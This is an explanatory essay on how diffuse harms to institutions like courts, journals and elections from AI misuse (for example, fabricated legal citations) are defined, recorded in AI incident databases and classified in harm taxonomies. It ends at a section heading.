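# Recording and measuring diffuse harms to institutions from AI misuse

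## What it means for AI misuse to harm an institution

People use AI systems to draft court filings, journal articles, peer reviews, news reports and comments on proposed regulations. Some of these drafts put false material before an institution that has to make a decision, such as a court, a scientific journal, an electoral authority or a ministry running a public consultation. Part of the damage then falls on the institution itself. This damage often injures no identifiable person, which makes it hard to record and harder to measure. Researchers, regulators and volunteer groups keep records of AI incidents, which are events where an AI system contributed to harm, and use them to classify, count and rank harms. How well these records capture harm to institutions depends on how that harm is defined.

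Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over a deposit. The tenant's lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and pastes the six it gives into a filing without looking them up. Two do not exist. The landlord's lawyer spends an afternoon searching for them and tells the judge, who also can't find them, disregards them and decides the dispute on real law. Because the judgment is correct, it is not obvious who was harmed.

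The landlord has a bill for the wasted afternoon. The judge lost an hour that another case needed, and the tenant may have lost a good argument that genuine precedents would have supported. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, began with these same losses when he listed the harms of a real filing of this kind. He then listed harms that do not clearly fall on any one person. Fake opinions can damage the reputation of the judges whose names appear on them. They also feed cynicism about lawyers and courts, which leaves no record comparable to the landlord's bill. And a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is authentic. This is an example of what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake.

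### Institutions, procedure and diffuse harm

An institution is a lasting body or practice that works by shared rules. Scholars often define the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* deals mainly with organisations, which it describes as structures of roles, tasks and rules that typically outlast the people who fill them. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), instead treats a court or a hospital as an organisation and reserves "institution" for the norms and tacit understandings, such as those of law or medicine, that many organisations share. The wide definition covers both. It needs to, because false material can reach a practice such as peer review, which has no staff or address, as well as a body such as an electoral commission.

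Procedural integrity is the degree to which an institution reaches its decisions by its own rules and from genuine inputs. In the deposit case the judge followed every rule, but the input was faulty. If nobody had checked, the decision could have rested on law that no court ever made, even though the procedure was flawless. Having to verify every citation is also a harm, even if judges catch every fake, because they can no longer take for granted the honesty of the lawyers in front of them. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on false citations in two cases, the English High Court repeated a judge's remark that justice depends on that trust.

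AI misuse can cause diffuse harm to an institution, which is harm spread over so many people or events that no single case shows its size. If judges and lawyers responded to a run of fake citations by spending ten extra minutes on each new filing, they would spend about 167,000 extra hours over a million filings. No litigant would notice the ten minutes on a bill, and no single fake citation would have caused the extra work.

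### Deceit, carelessness and ordinary use

AI misuse covers two kinds of conduct that the law clearly distinguishes. A person may use an AI system to deceive or manipulate, or may use it carelessly in breach of a duty, as the tenant's lawyer did.

In English law, the penalty for putting false material before a court depends largely on what the person knew and intended. Doing so deliberately to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Contempt of court, which carries a maximum of two years, requires that the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The High Court held that negligence is not enough for contempt. A lawyer who simply failed to check the material will probably be referred to the professional regulator, and may be ordered to pay the costs that the failure caused.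 The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported that the two lawyers in *Ayinde* avoided contempt proceedings.

Carelessness can also turn into bad faith. One of the lawyers before Castel had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it, and didn't disclose this. Castel based the finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and on false and misleading statements to the court. Much of the misconduct came after the first warning, and the record would have been very different if the lawyers had honestly admitted the problem then.

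Whether a lawyer cites a false precedent deliberately or carelessly matters less to the court than to the lawyer, because the judge reads the same filing either way. Intent probably does affect detection, since a deceiver has a reason to hide the fabrication, while a careless user leaves citations that anyone can look up. Counts of discovered cases are therefore likely to overrepresent careless ones.

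AI could also harm institutions without being misused. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems wear institutions down even when people use them as their makers intended, because the systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. They call current systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw mainly from the design of a technology, but even a weaker version complicates measurement. If a court's work gets worse over five years, some of the decline may come from fabricated filings and some from judges' reliance on legitimate AI summaries, and measuring the total decline would not separate the two. Attribution here means showing that AI, and not something else, caused a recorded event or a measured change, but a claim about misuse must also show that misuse of AI, rather than its intended use, was the cause.

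### Trust can fall for good reasons

Much public discussion of harm to institutions is about trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude people hold, trustworthiness is a property of whoever they rely on, and trust is well grounded only when the two match. The entry takes trust between persons as its model, so applying it to a court or a journal is an extension, though a fairly natural one.

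In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well. Her examples are professional investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the measles vaccine and so exposed children to measles. Nobody can work out how trustworthy something is from how many people trust it, just as O'Neill says 50,000 customers who like a biscuit can all be wrong.

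A fall in trust is a harm only if the institution deserved the trust. If a journal has begun to publish papers because of fabricated reviews, readers who stop trusting it are right to do so. The harm occurred earlier, in the editorial process. If those readers also stop trusting careful journals, that is a further harm, because those journals still deserve to be trusted.

Procedure can also decay while trust holds steady, because undetected fakes don't make the news. Suppose two courts receive the same number of invented precedents. One catches them all and publicly names the lawyers, which gives the newspapers a story every month, while the other catches none. The first court has the sounder procedure but may well end up with the worse reputation. O'Neill's explanation for why attitudes of trust are so much easier to study than trustworthiness also applies here, since the untrustworthy have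 to hide that they are untrustworthy.

### Whose interest suffers, and how many acts it takes

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha offers the most useful vocabulary for the part of the damage that doesn't fall on particular people. Following the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest it is. Her running example is a police force with a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. Someone who is discriminated against because of it suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and societal harm is a setback to that interest.

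In the deposit case, the afternoon the landlord lost is an individual harm, and all the afternoons that opponents have lost to invented precedents are a collective harm. The societal harm is to the integrity of the justice system, in which, as Smuha points out, even people who never go to court have an interest. Her examples mostly concern systems that authorities or companies deploy, and she wrote before chatbots that draft legal arguments were widely used. Her categories still apply because they depend on who bears the harm, regardless of how AI was involved.

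Smuha also explains why individual complaints will not reveal this sort of harm. Victims often do not know they have been harmed, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. If the fake precedents had gone unnoticed, the landlord might have lost without learning why. In the threshold problem, the loss is real but too small to be worth a lawsuit. In what she calls the egocentrism problem, people consent to a practice because they benefit from it, and their consent leaves everyone else unprotected. Societal harm also tends to appear late, and it usually builds up as many people repeat the same conduct.

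Feinberg called harms that build up in this way accumulative harms. As Kernohan reports his view in *Rights against Polluters*, an accumulative harm is a harm to a person that many people's actions cause together, though no single action would be sufficient to cause it. Exhaust from many cars, for example, can make the air unhealthy even though exhaust from one car hurts nobody.

Feinberg and Smuha describe different aspects of harm. Feinberg's account concerns how harm is caused, by many acts that are harmless alone but together harm a person. Smuha's societal harm concerns who or what is harmed, and could in principle come from one act, such as a single forged recording that swings an election. Invented precedents fit Feinberg's exhaust model only in part, because each one does some harm by itself, to the opponent and the judge. Together, they also reduce the court's ability to take a citation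 on trust, though one careless lawyer makes no visible difference to that.

Kagan (2011) describes a general puzzle in which enough people performing an act may produce a bad result, even though each person's own act seems to have changed nothing. A lawyer who files a fake citation could use this as an excuse. Kagan responds by looking for thresholds. Suppose every thousandth fake citation pushes the courts into a new verification rule that creates 1,000 hours of work. A lawyer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the rule, so one fake citation adds an expected hour of work (1,000 ÷ 1,000), which is small but not zero. Critics doubt that such thresholds always exist. Courts seem to be a mixed case, because a new filing rule arrives on a particular day, while cynicism presumably builds gradually.

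### Institutions as victims in law

Long before AI, judges accepted that someone can wrong a court as well as a party. The High Court cites a 1951 case in which the claimants disguised an unenforceable gambling debt as an ordinary account, and the attempt to deceive the court was itself a contempt. Perjury is a crime whether or not the other side is harmed by it. American federal law also makes it a crime to forge a federal judge's signature or a court's seal. The Louisiana Law Blog notes that this statute did not apply to the invented opinions in *Mata*, because they carried neither a forged signature nor a forged seal.

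The fullest statement of what it means to harm an institution comes from a patent dispute over glassmaking. In 1926 the Hartford-Empire company was struggling to patent a way of feeding molten glass into moulds. Its officials and lawyers prepared an article praising the method, persuaded a well-known union president to sign it as his own, and had a trade journal publish it. Hartford got the patent and later sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. An appeals court quoted the article at length and ruled for Hartford in 1932, and Hazel-Atlas gave up and paid $1 million. Nine years later, proof of who had really written the article emerged in another trial, and the Supreme Court ordered the 1932 judgment set aside.

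In *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.*, Hartford had hidden who wrote an article that it relied on in court. Justice Black (1944) called this deceit "a wrong against the institutions set up to protect and safeguard the public". Hazel-Atlas might have uncovered the fraud sooner, but Black thought the integrity of the courts could not depend on a litigant's diligence. He also saw no need to establish how far the article had swayed the judges, which nobody could do. Even if every word of the article was true, that did not excuse Hartford for concealing who wrote it.

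The point about authorship is especially relevant to AI misuse. If someone submitted a thousand machine-written letters to a public consultation under the names of people who never saw them, the letters would corrupt the procedure on Black's reasoning, even if they made sound points. Nobody would have to prove that they changed the outcome. But Black was dealing with a fraud planned by a company and its lawyers. The case gives much less support for saying that the tenant's lawyer, who was merely lazy, wronged the court in the same sense.

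### The objection that only people can suffer harm

A sceptic can accept all these legal rules but deny that they show much, on the grounds that lawmakers protect courts because people need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of "atomistic" theories that treat institutions as made up of individuals' actions and tend to locate moral value in individuals. Institutions then have value "only derivatively", so far as they serve what people want or need. If that is right, "harm to the court" is shorthand for harm to people, and anyone who uses the phrase should be able to say which people.

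The premise is plausible, but the last step fails. For a harm to count, someone has to be worse off, but nobody has to be able to identify them. In the ten-minutes example, litigants pay for 167,000 hours of checking, even though none of them could prove their share. Kernohan reaches a similar conclusion about pollution. He argues that the leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative, and that regulators should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

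European rules that implement the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information and justice, let members of the public request information that authorities hold, comment on projects and challenge unlawful decisions. Smuha stresses that they can do so without showing any harm to themselves, and she proposes giving the public similar rights concerning AI.

Anyone who argues that institutions matter through their effects on people must accept that a breach of procedure that never leaves anyone worse off is not a harm, however improper it was. Someone who claims that AI misuse is damaging the courts must then explain how the damage reaches people, such as through longer waits, higher bills, wrong decisions, or rulings that litigants feel free to ignore. Pollution is easier to measure because an instrument can detect what is in the air. Smuha concedes that the rule of law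 can't be measured so directly, and suggests breaking it into concrete elements that someone can assess one at a time, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index.

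## How an event gets into an AI incident database

Measuring harm to a court or an election requires a record of the events that caused it. Much of the public record for AI is in three collections, all of which rely mainly on news reports. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit articles, and human editors decide what to do with them. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to find and sort the news. The third is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later opened to the public.

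### Three definitions of an incident

The AIID's editors use the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. In a near harm, the system set off a chain of events that could easily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped them.

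The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to "property, communities or the environment". The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these harms but hasn't yet.

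Of the three definitions, only AIAAIC's requires an incident to be sudden. It defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm.

### Whether damage to a court or an election qualifies

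The AIID can record harm to institutions such as courts, although its definition, read literally, covers only harm to people, property and the environment. In the guide's detailed rules, Atherton and McGregor count "institutional or political harm" as real-world harm and accept a public institution or a social system as the harmed party. If a lawyer catches an AI-invented precedent in a private draft, they normally treat it as just a product error. It becomes an incident once it enters a consequential legal workflow, for instance in a court filing, and editors can then list the court, the parties or "judicial integrity" as harmed.

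The filing in the deposit case, in which the tenant's lawyer cited two invented precedents, would therefore qualify. It was a specific event with a date, a known kind of AI system helped cause it, it did harm, and the judge's remarks are evidence. Even a corrected filing can count, so it would qualify although the judge disregarded the fakes. But the record would cover only that filing, not the extra checking of later ones.

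Election cases are harder to classify. Atherton and McGregor treat a false AI-generated video of a candidate as an incident if it circulates and prompts an official complaint. An attack image does not qualify merely because it is political and misleading. Editors look for a bounded use of the material and a documented bad effect on a person, an institution, the political process or what people can reliably know. This excludes a lot of trivial material, but it also lets editors accept a complaint in place of evidence of damage. A complaint shows only that somebody objected, and people can rarely document how a video affected the vote.

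The test of what would have happened without AI is hard to apply to public consultations for a different reason. Campaigners were sending in identical form letters long before chatbots existed, so an editor looking at ten thousand machine-written comments cannot easily tell whether a similar number would have arrived anyway.

The closest term to "institutions" in the OECD's definition is "communities", and the definition does not make clear whether that covers a court or an electorate. Some events might also qualify as rights violations, since a forged recording might violate voting rights and a fabricated precedent might violate the right to a fair trial. In practice, language models decide. One OpenAI model discards events that look unrelated, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither, first from a summary of the event and then from each article about it. The event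 takes the most common label among its articles, so one first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Whether a fabricated precedent counts as harm to a "community" may therefore depend on how news articles describe it.

AIAAIC's definition of an incident does not specify a victim, which makes it the easiest definition for harm to an institution to meet. The event must be sudden, public and disruptive, like the release of a fake recording two days before a vote. A journal that slowly fills with fabricated reviews meets none of these criteria until someone exposes it. However, AIAAIC also invites reports of controversies through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and is particularly interested in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash. Gradual damage can therefore enter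 the repository as a controversy if people are already arguing about it in public.

A definition of an AI incident could include harms to institutions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) extends the list of things an incident can harm to legal rights, infrastructure and "the public interest". This would remove the doubt about whether harm to courts and elections counts, but it would not help with damage that nobody can tie to an event.

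### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AIID had a backlog of reports that its editors could neither accept nor comfortably reject. In a blog post, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) blamed the definition of an incident, which they called "eventy" because a risk has to turn into a harm before it counts. They proposed a remedy in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). An incident would remain a harm or near harm that has happened. An issue would be an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where specialists list a software weakness separately from any break-in that exploits it.

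For example, at least nine reports covered facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but the editors had not admitted any of them because none described a known case of the system misidentifying someone. The database could include the system immediately as an issue.

The same example raised the opposite problem, because editors would soon be overwhelmed if every misidentification came to light and they had to write up each one. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the variant, an incident with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. A variant takes the original incident's number, followed by a dot and a second number.

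The same conduct can add different numbers of incidents to a database, depending on how it is reported and how editors classify it. Suppose 200 lawyers file invented precedents in one year. If editors treat each filing as a separate incident, the database gains 200 entries. If they treat the later filings as variants of the first, it gains one entry with 199 variants. A study that estimates there were 200 such filings, without identifying any of them, would be recorded as an issue and would not add to the number of incidents.

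The variant category was made for repeated harms but may fit invented legal precedents badly. Atherton and McGregor require the same AI system in both events, and they advise a looser "related incident" link if either system is unknown. Lawyers don't always say which chatbot they used, and editors may not guess. The guide also lets editors open a new incident when merging would hide distinct people, places or institutional responses. This makes sense for researching a particular case, but it makes the total number of incidents depend on editors' judgment.

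The ten extra minutes of checking per filing are less likely to appear at all, because they would look like what Atherton and McGregor call ordinary friction, which falls below their threshold for harm. If a researcher added up the minutes, the total would be an aggregate finding not tied to any identifiable event, so it would qualify as an issue at most.

### Six filters between an event and a record

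An event can meet a database's definition and still never appear in it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that it has to pass. Invented precedents can fail at any of them:

1. *Detection.* Someone has to notice the harm. If neither the opponent nor the judge looks up the precedents, the case ends here.
2. *Attribution.* Someone has to recognise AI as the source. A judge may put a wrong citation down to careless notes.
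3. *Recording.* Someone has to make a record, and it has to survive. A rebuke in a hearing that nobody transcribes leaves none.
4. *Disclosure and reporting.* The record has to reach a person who reports it, such as a journalist who reads court orders.
5. *Capture.* The database has to pick up the report.
6. *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition.

The losses multiply. If *p*₁ is the share of events that pass the first filter, *p*₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then

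share recorded = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

Nobody knows the real pass rates, but hypothetical ones show how much they affect the counts. If each of the six filters passes 90% of events, the database records 0.9⁶, or 53%, of them. If each passes half, it records 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. For two kinds of harm that each occur 1,000 times, one filtered at each rate, the database would show about 531 of the first and 16 of the second, and a reader who took the counts at face value would think the first was more than 30 times as common. Even one bad filter can cause a large loss, since five filters that pass 90% and one that passes 10% together let through only 6% of events.

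Mengesha and colleagues expect a harm to have the best chance of entering a database if it is acute, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, and has a vocal English-speaking victim. One of their examples is a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. They give the worst odds to slow, diffuse and systemic harms, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. In that example, no claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about the model, and the company replaces it before anyone has described the pattern.

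Courts are fairly well placed by that standard, compared with other institutions. Opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes, and judges often explain their decisions in writing. Peer review, by contrast, usually happens in private. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people hide unsanctioned AI use in academic and other workplaces, so reports of it may be rare even if the practice is common. A database could therefore hold many more invented precedents than fabricated reviews even if fabricated reviews were more common.

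The fifth filter depends heavily on a few people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of them submit what they happen to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) studied 962 AIID incidents and spoke informally with one of the most prolific contributors, who would stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. They also found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system, and thought the cluster might reflect the interests of a few editors. They think the data, like incident reports in other fields, reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harm occurs.

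### What counts as one incident

The databases' incident counts differ widely. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in AIM, which also listed 5,312 hazards. The AIID had a little over 300 incidents in 2022 and 962 in March 2025. By late September 2026, the highest incident number on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. That is probably slightly more than the number of incidents in the database, because editors retire a number when they merge two records.

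AIM is larger partly because it searches more widely. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. AIM's software examines about 1,000 AI-related events daily. The OECD says in one place that AIM keeps about 10 of these a day and in another that it keeps 30, so AIM discards at least 97% of them.

But AIM also splits single events. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. AIM then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones it already holds and can merge them, but this evidently doesn't catch every duplicate. Court cases seem especially likely to be split, because news about them comes out slowly. A newspaper might report the fake precedents in March, the hearing in May and the lawyer's fine in July, and AIM could record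 three incidents. Under the AIID's rules the hearing and the fine are later stages of the same event, and editors attach the new articles to the existing record.

Composite stories inflate AIM's count further. These are articles about a pattern, such as a feature on the rise of fake citations. Mengesha and colleagues found that they get past AIM's filters even though they describe no single incident. For diffuse harm, such a feature may be the only entry that comes close to describing the cumulative damage, yet it adds one to the total, the same as a report of a single bad filing.

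Mengesha and colleagues show how large these effects can be using cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, a problem far removed from harms to institutions. AIM had 77 matching American incidents for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained. The AIID held only 12 matching records for the year, but a language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of that estimate came from two composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

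The AIID also deliberately merges related events into one incident. Atherton and McGregor treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if it has the same operators, tools, targets and aim, and they tell editors not to open a record for every post or image. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give two examples of disinformation that each count as one incident. The first is the alleged use of generative AI by Kremlin-linked groups to spread propaganda across Latin America, which involved many separate acts. The second is a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The current rules also allow a campaign and a notable episode within it to have separate records, so the same act can contribute to two records.

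No unit for counting incidents is clearly right. Counting every post would fill the database with entries from one busy network of fake accounts, while counting campaigns gives a month of mass deception the same weight as one video. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's open problems, along with deciding when an incident begins and ends. For now, the number of election incidents in a year is a poor guide to how much deception voters encountered.

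### Harms with no triggering event

Li and colleagues analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so they concluded that harms that build up over time without such an event are unlikely to appear in them. Their examples include the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which would take months or years to measure. They considered it speculative to infer such harms from the incidents they had, so their figures on who gets hurt cover only short-term harm.

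One of their findings suggests how a cumulative harm sometimes gets into a database. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that their editors could not cope and closed their online submission portals. An editor could easily have rejected any one of these submissions, so none would have been an incident by itself. But a portal closes on a particular day, and the closure makes a good news story. Databases seem to record accumulated damage mainly when an institution visibly stops coping, because there is no event to report if its staff keep up by working longer hours.

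Richards and colleagues locate the problem earlier, in the press. News outlets favour surprising or controversial stories and are likely to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described. On this account, a broader definition of an incident would do little to capture diffuse harm, because journalists would not have written the articles that a database needs. The OECD's definition, for example, includes a "circumstance or series of events", which could describe the slow decline of a journal, but AIM can only include what its news service has already grouped as coverage of a particular event.

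Paeth and colleagues, who have all worked on the AIID, wrote in 2024 that the database does index harms to society as a whole, including some that may be invisible in any one person's case. Their example is a record about YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It was unclear whether anyone who saw the videos had suffered direct harm. They acknowledged that such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Under the stricter 2026 guide, editors should treat a source that presents only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, as an issue rather than an incident. The YouTube record might not be accepted as an incident today, although editors may depart from the guide's default rules.

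### What the counts can support

There is good reason to require a specific event, because other people can check it. Anyone who doubts the record of an invented precedent can open the filing, search for the case and read what the judge wrote. A claim that AI is eroding confidence in the courts cannot be checked this way, and a database that accepted such claims would soon fill with opinion. The people who run these databases do not present them as complete. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. The OECD's *AI Incidents* calls media reports a starting point and says they probably capture only a small subset of incidents.

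Mengesha and colleagues defend the totals as lower bounds because so much harm goes unreported that, they argue, even a database which counts some incidents twice probably stays below the true figure. In their self-harm example, they estimate that there were roughly 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. AIM's 77 entries were therefore a safe minimum despite the duplicates, but far too low to show the scale of the harm.

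The argument is weaker for harms to institutions, for two reasons. First, the records are allegations, and it can be hard to establish that an AI system produced a video or a comment. If later reporting undermines the claim, AIID editors may have to withdraw the incident, which lowers the minimum. Second, the minimum covers only events, not their wider effects. Two hundred recorded filings show that lawyers filed invented precedents at least 200 times, but not how much checking other lawyers and judges now do, or how much people doubt genuine rulings.

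Lower bounds also can't show which of two institutions has the larger problem. If a database lists 200 incidents in courts and 20 in scientific journals, both figures can be correct minimums even if the journals have the larger problem. The OECD is fairly careful about this. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can be measured from news stories.

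## How harm classifications treat institutions and trust

After an event enters a database, an annotator labels the harm it did using a harm taxonomy, which is a fixed set of categories. The labels determine what researchers can later find and count. If the annotator labels the deposit case "financial loss" because the landlord paid for a wasted afternoon, a search for harm to courts will miss it.

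In a harm taxonomy, an institution such as a court can be a victim, counted as worse off itself, or merely the setting where a litigant came to harm. It can also be a route, meaning that damage to the court counts only because it goes on to harm people. Anyone who believes that only people can suffer harm will prefer to treat institutions as routes, but then needs a way to record harm to people whom nobody can identify.

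### Four conditions for an AI harm

One of the best-documented taxonomies comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe CSET's AI Harm Framework, which grew out of a year spent labelling about 100 AIID incidents. Under the framework, an AI harm has four elements:

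1. *An entity.* This is the person, place or thing that experienced the harm. Companies, infrastructure and government agencies all qualify.
2. *A harm event or a harm issue.* In an event, harm definitely occurred. In an issue, it did not occur but reasonably could have.
3. *A direct link.* The harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the system need not be the only cause.
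4. *An AI system.* Each organisation that uses the framework supplies its own definition of AI.

A harm is not directly linked to AI just because an AI system was present. In 2017 a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check, and Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm. But a harm can be directly linked to AI even when the user made a mistake or had bad intent, if the system's output was instrumental in causing it. The deposit case therefore counts as an AI harm, because the court is an entity and the judge would not have lost an hour if the chatbot had given six real precedents.

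The ten extra minutes a judge spends checking each filing probably don't meet the definition of harm, because nobody could trace them to the behaviour of a particular AI system. If all the citations in a filing are real, no system has misbehaved in that case, and the judge is checking because of fakes in other people's filings. It is also unclear whether a practice such as peer review counts as a "person, place or thing".

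### Where loss of trust falls

Hoffmann and Frase's framework divides harms into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe a tangible harm, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. The standard categories are injury, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Nobody can directly observe an intangible harm, although its causes and consequences may be visible. Hoffmann and Frase list "loss of trust or belief" among the intangible harms, along with psychological harm and damage to a company's reputation.

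No harm is both tangible and intangible, but a harm of one kind can lead to a harm of the other. If people who distrust a court pay for private arbitration instead, their distrust is an intangible harm that leads to a tangible one, the arbitrator's fees.

The framework mentions loss of trust only as an example, not as one of its suggested categories of intangible harm. Those categories are detrimental content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and infringement of privacy. Organisations can add their own, so a court service could add loss of trust in courts. Anyone who keeps the default list would have to record loss of trust under "other".

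The framework is more helpful for measuring the work that AI misuse creates. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that a vehicle maintenance depot might treat lost time as a tangible harm. By the same reasoning, a court could treat the hours its judges spend checking citations as tangible, because someone could log them. The judges' inability to trust citations, which is why they check them, would remain intangible.

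### Identifiable victims and describable groups

CSET's annotators used CSETv1, a version of the general framework adapted to the AIID. This version covers only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were fairly frequent in the AIID, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. Loss of trust is not included, and would have been harder to assess.

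For a tangible harm, CSETv1 requires a specific and "potentially identifiable" entity, such as patients wrongly told by a faulty diagnostic tool that they had cancer. An annotator does not need their names, but the names must exist somewhere. For an intangible harm, the entity only has to be "characterizable", meaning an annotator can describe the group it belongs to. Hoffmann and Frase lowered the threshold because misinformation and discrimination often affect whole groups. In one of their examples, an advertising system showed adverts for criminal-record checks more often when people searched for names associated with Black Americans. An annotator can describe the people with those names without identifying anyone the adverts hurt.

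This lower threshold suits diffuse harm. An annotator can record harm from a fake recording of a candidate without identifying a voter who believed it, because "voters in the district" is description enough. But the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, which explains each field to annotators, defines a characterizable class as "descriptions of different populations of people", with park visitors and Twitter users as examples. A court can be the victim of a tangible harm in CSETv1, such as a financial loss, but it is not a population, so an annotator would have to describe damage to its integrity as harm to litigants or some other group.

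The record may then leave out the court. CSETv1 has a field for the sector where the AI system was deployed, but in the deposit case the system was used in the lawyer's office. Another field covers people's access to public services, including voting. A fake recording that misleads voters without keeping anyone from a polling station would probably be marked "no" in that field.

The CSET conditions also exclude many incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 incidents in law enforcement met the CSET definition of AI harm, compared with 9 of 13 in public administration and 6 of 15 in education. A count of incidents can therefore differ widely from a count of AI harms. These figures can't show that harm is rarer in education than in law enforcement, because the numbers are small and, as Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET did not choose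 the incidents at random.

### When nobody can tell whether harm has occurred

For tangible harm, CSETv1 separates harm events from near misses and issues, which resemble the AIID's near harms and issues. For intangible harm, it does not separate harm that happened from harm that might have happened. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line is inherently less clear and that AIID reports often lack the detail needed to draw it. They give the example of a child who watches a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and perhaps the child's tears, but the harm could occur without tears and, unlike a broken arm, is hard to verify afterwards.

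In the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, annotators had to say whether each incident had caused harm or nearly caused it. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they chose "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear/unknown" for 44. These figures suggest that annotators often struggled to make the distinction, but they cover harms of every type, so they don't prove that intangible harms were the cause. Still, if annotators could not make the distinction in 44 out of 100 cases, there was little reason to keep it for the harms that are hardest to observe.

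CSETv1 counts damaged and undamaged institutions together, which makes its totals hard to interpret for anyone who studies institutions. If it recorded 50 harms to democratic norms, those could be 50 elections that were damaged, 50 that were not, or a mix.

### A taxonomy with its own category for institutional trust

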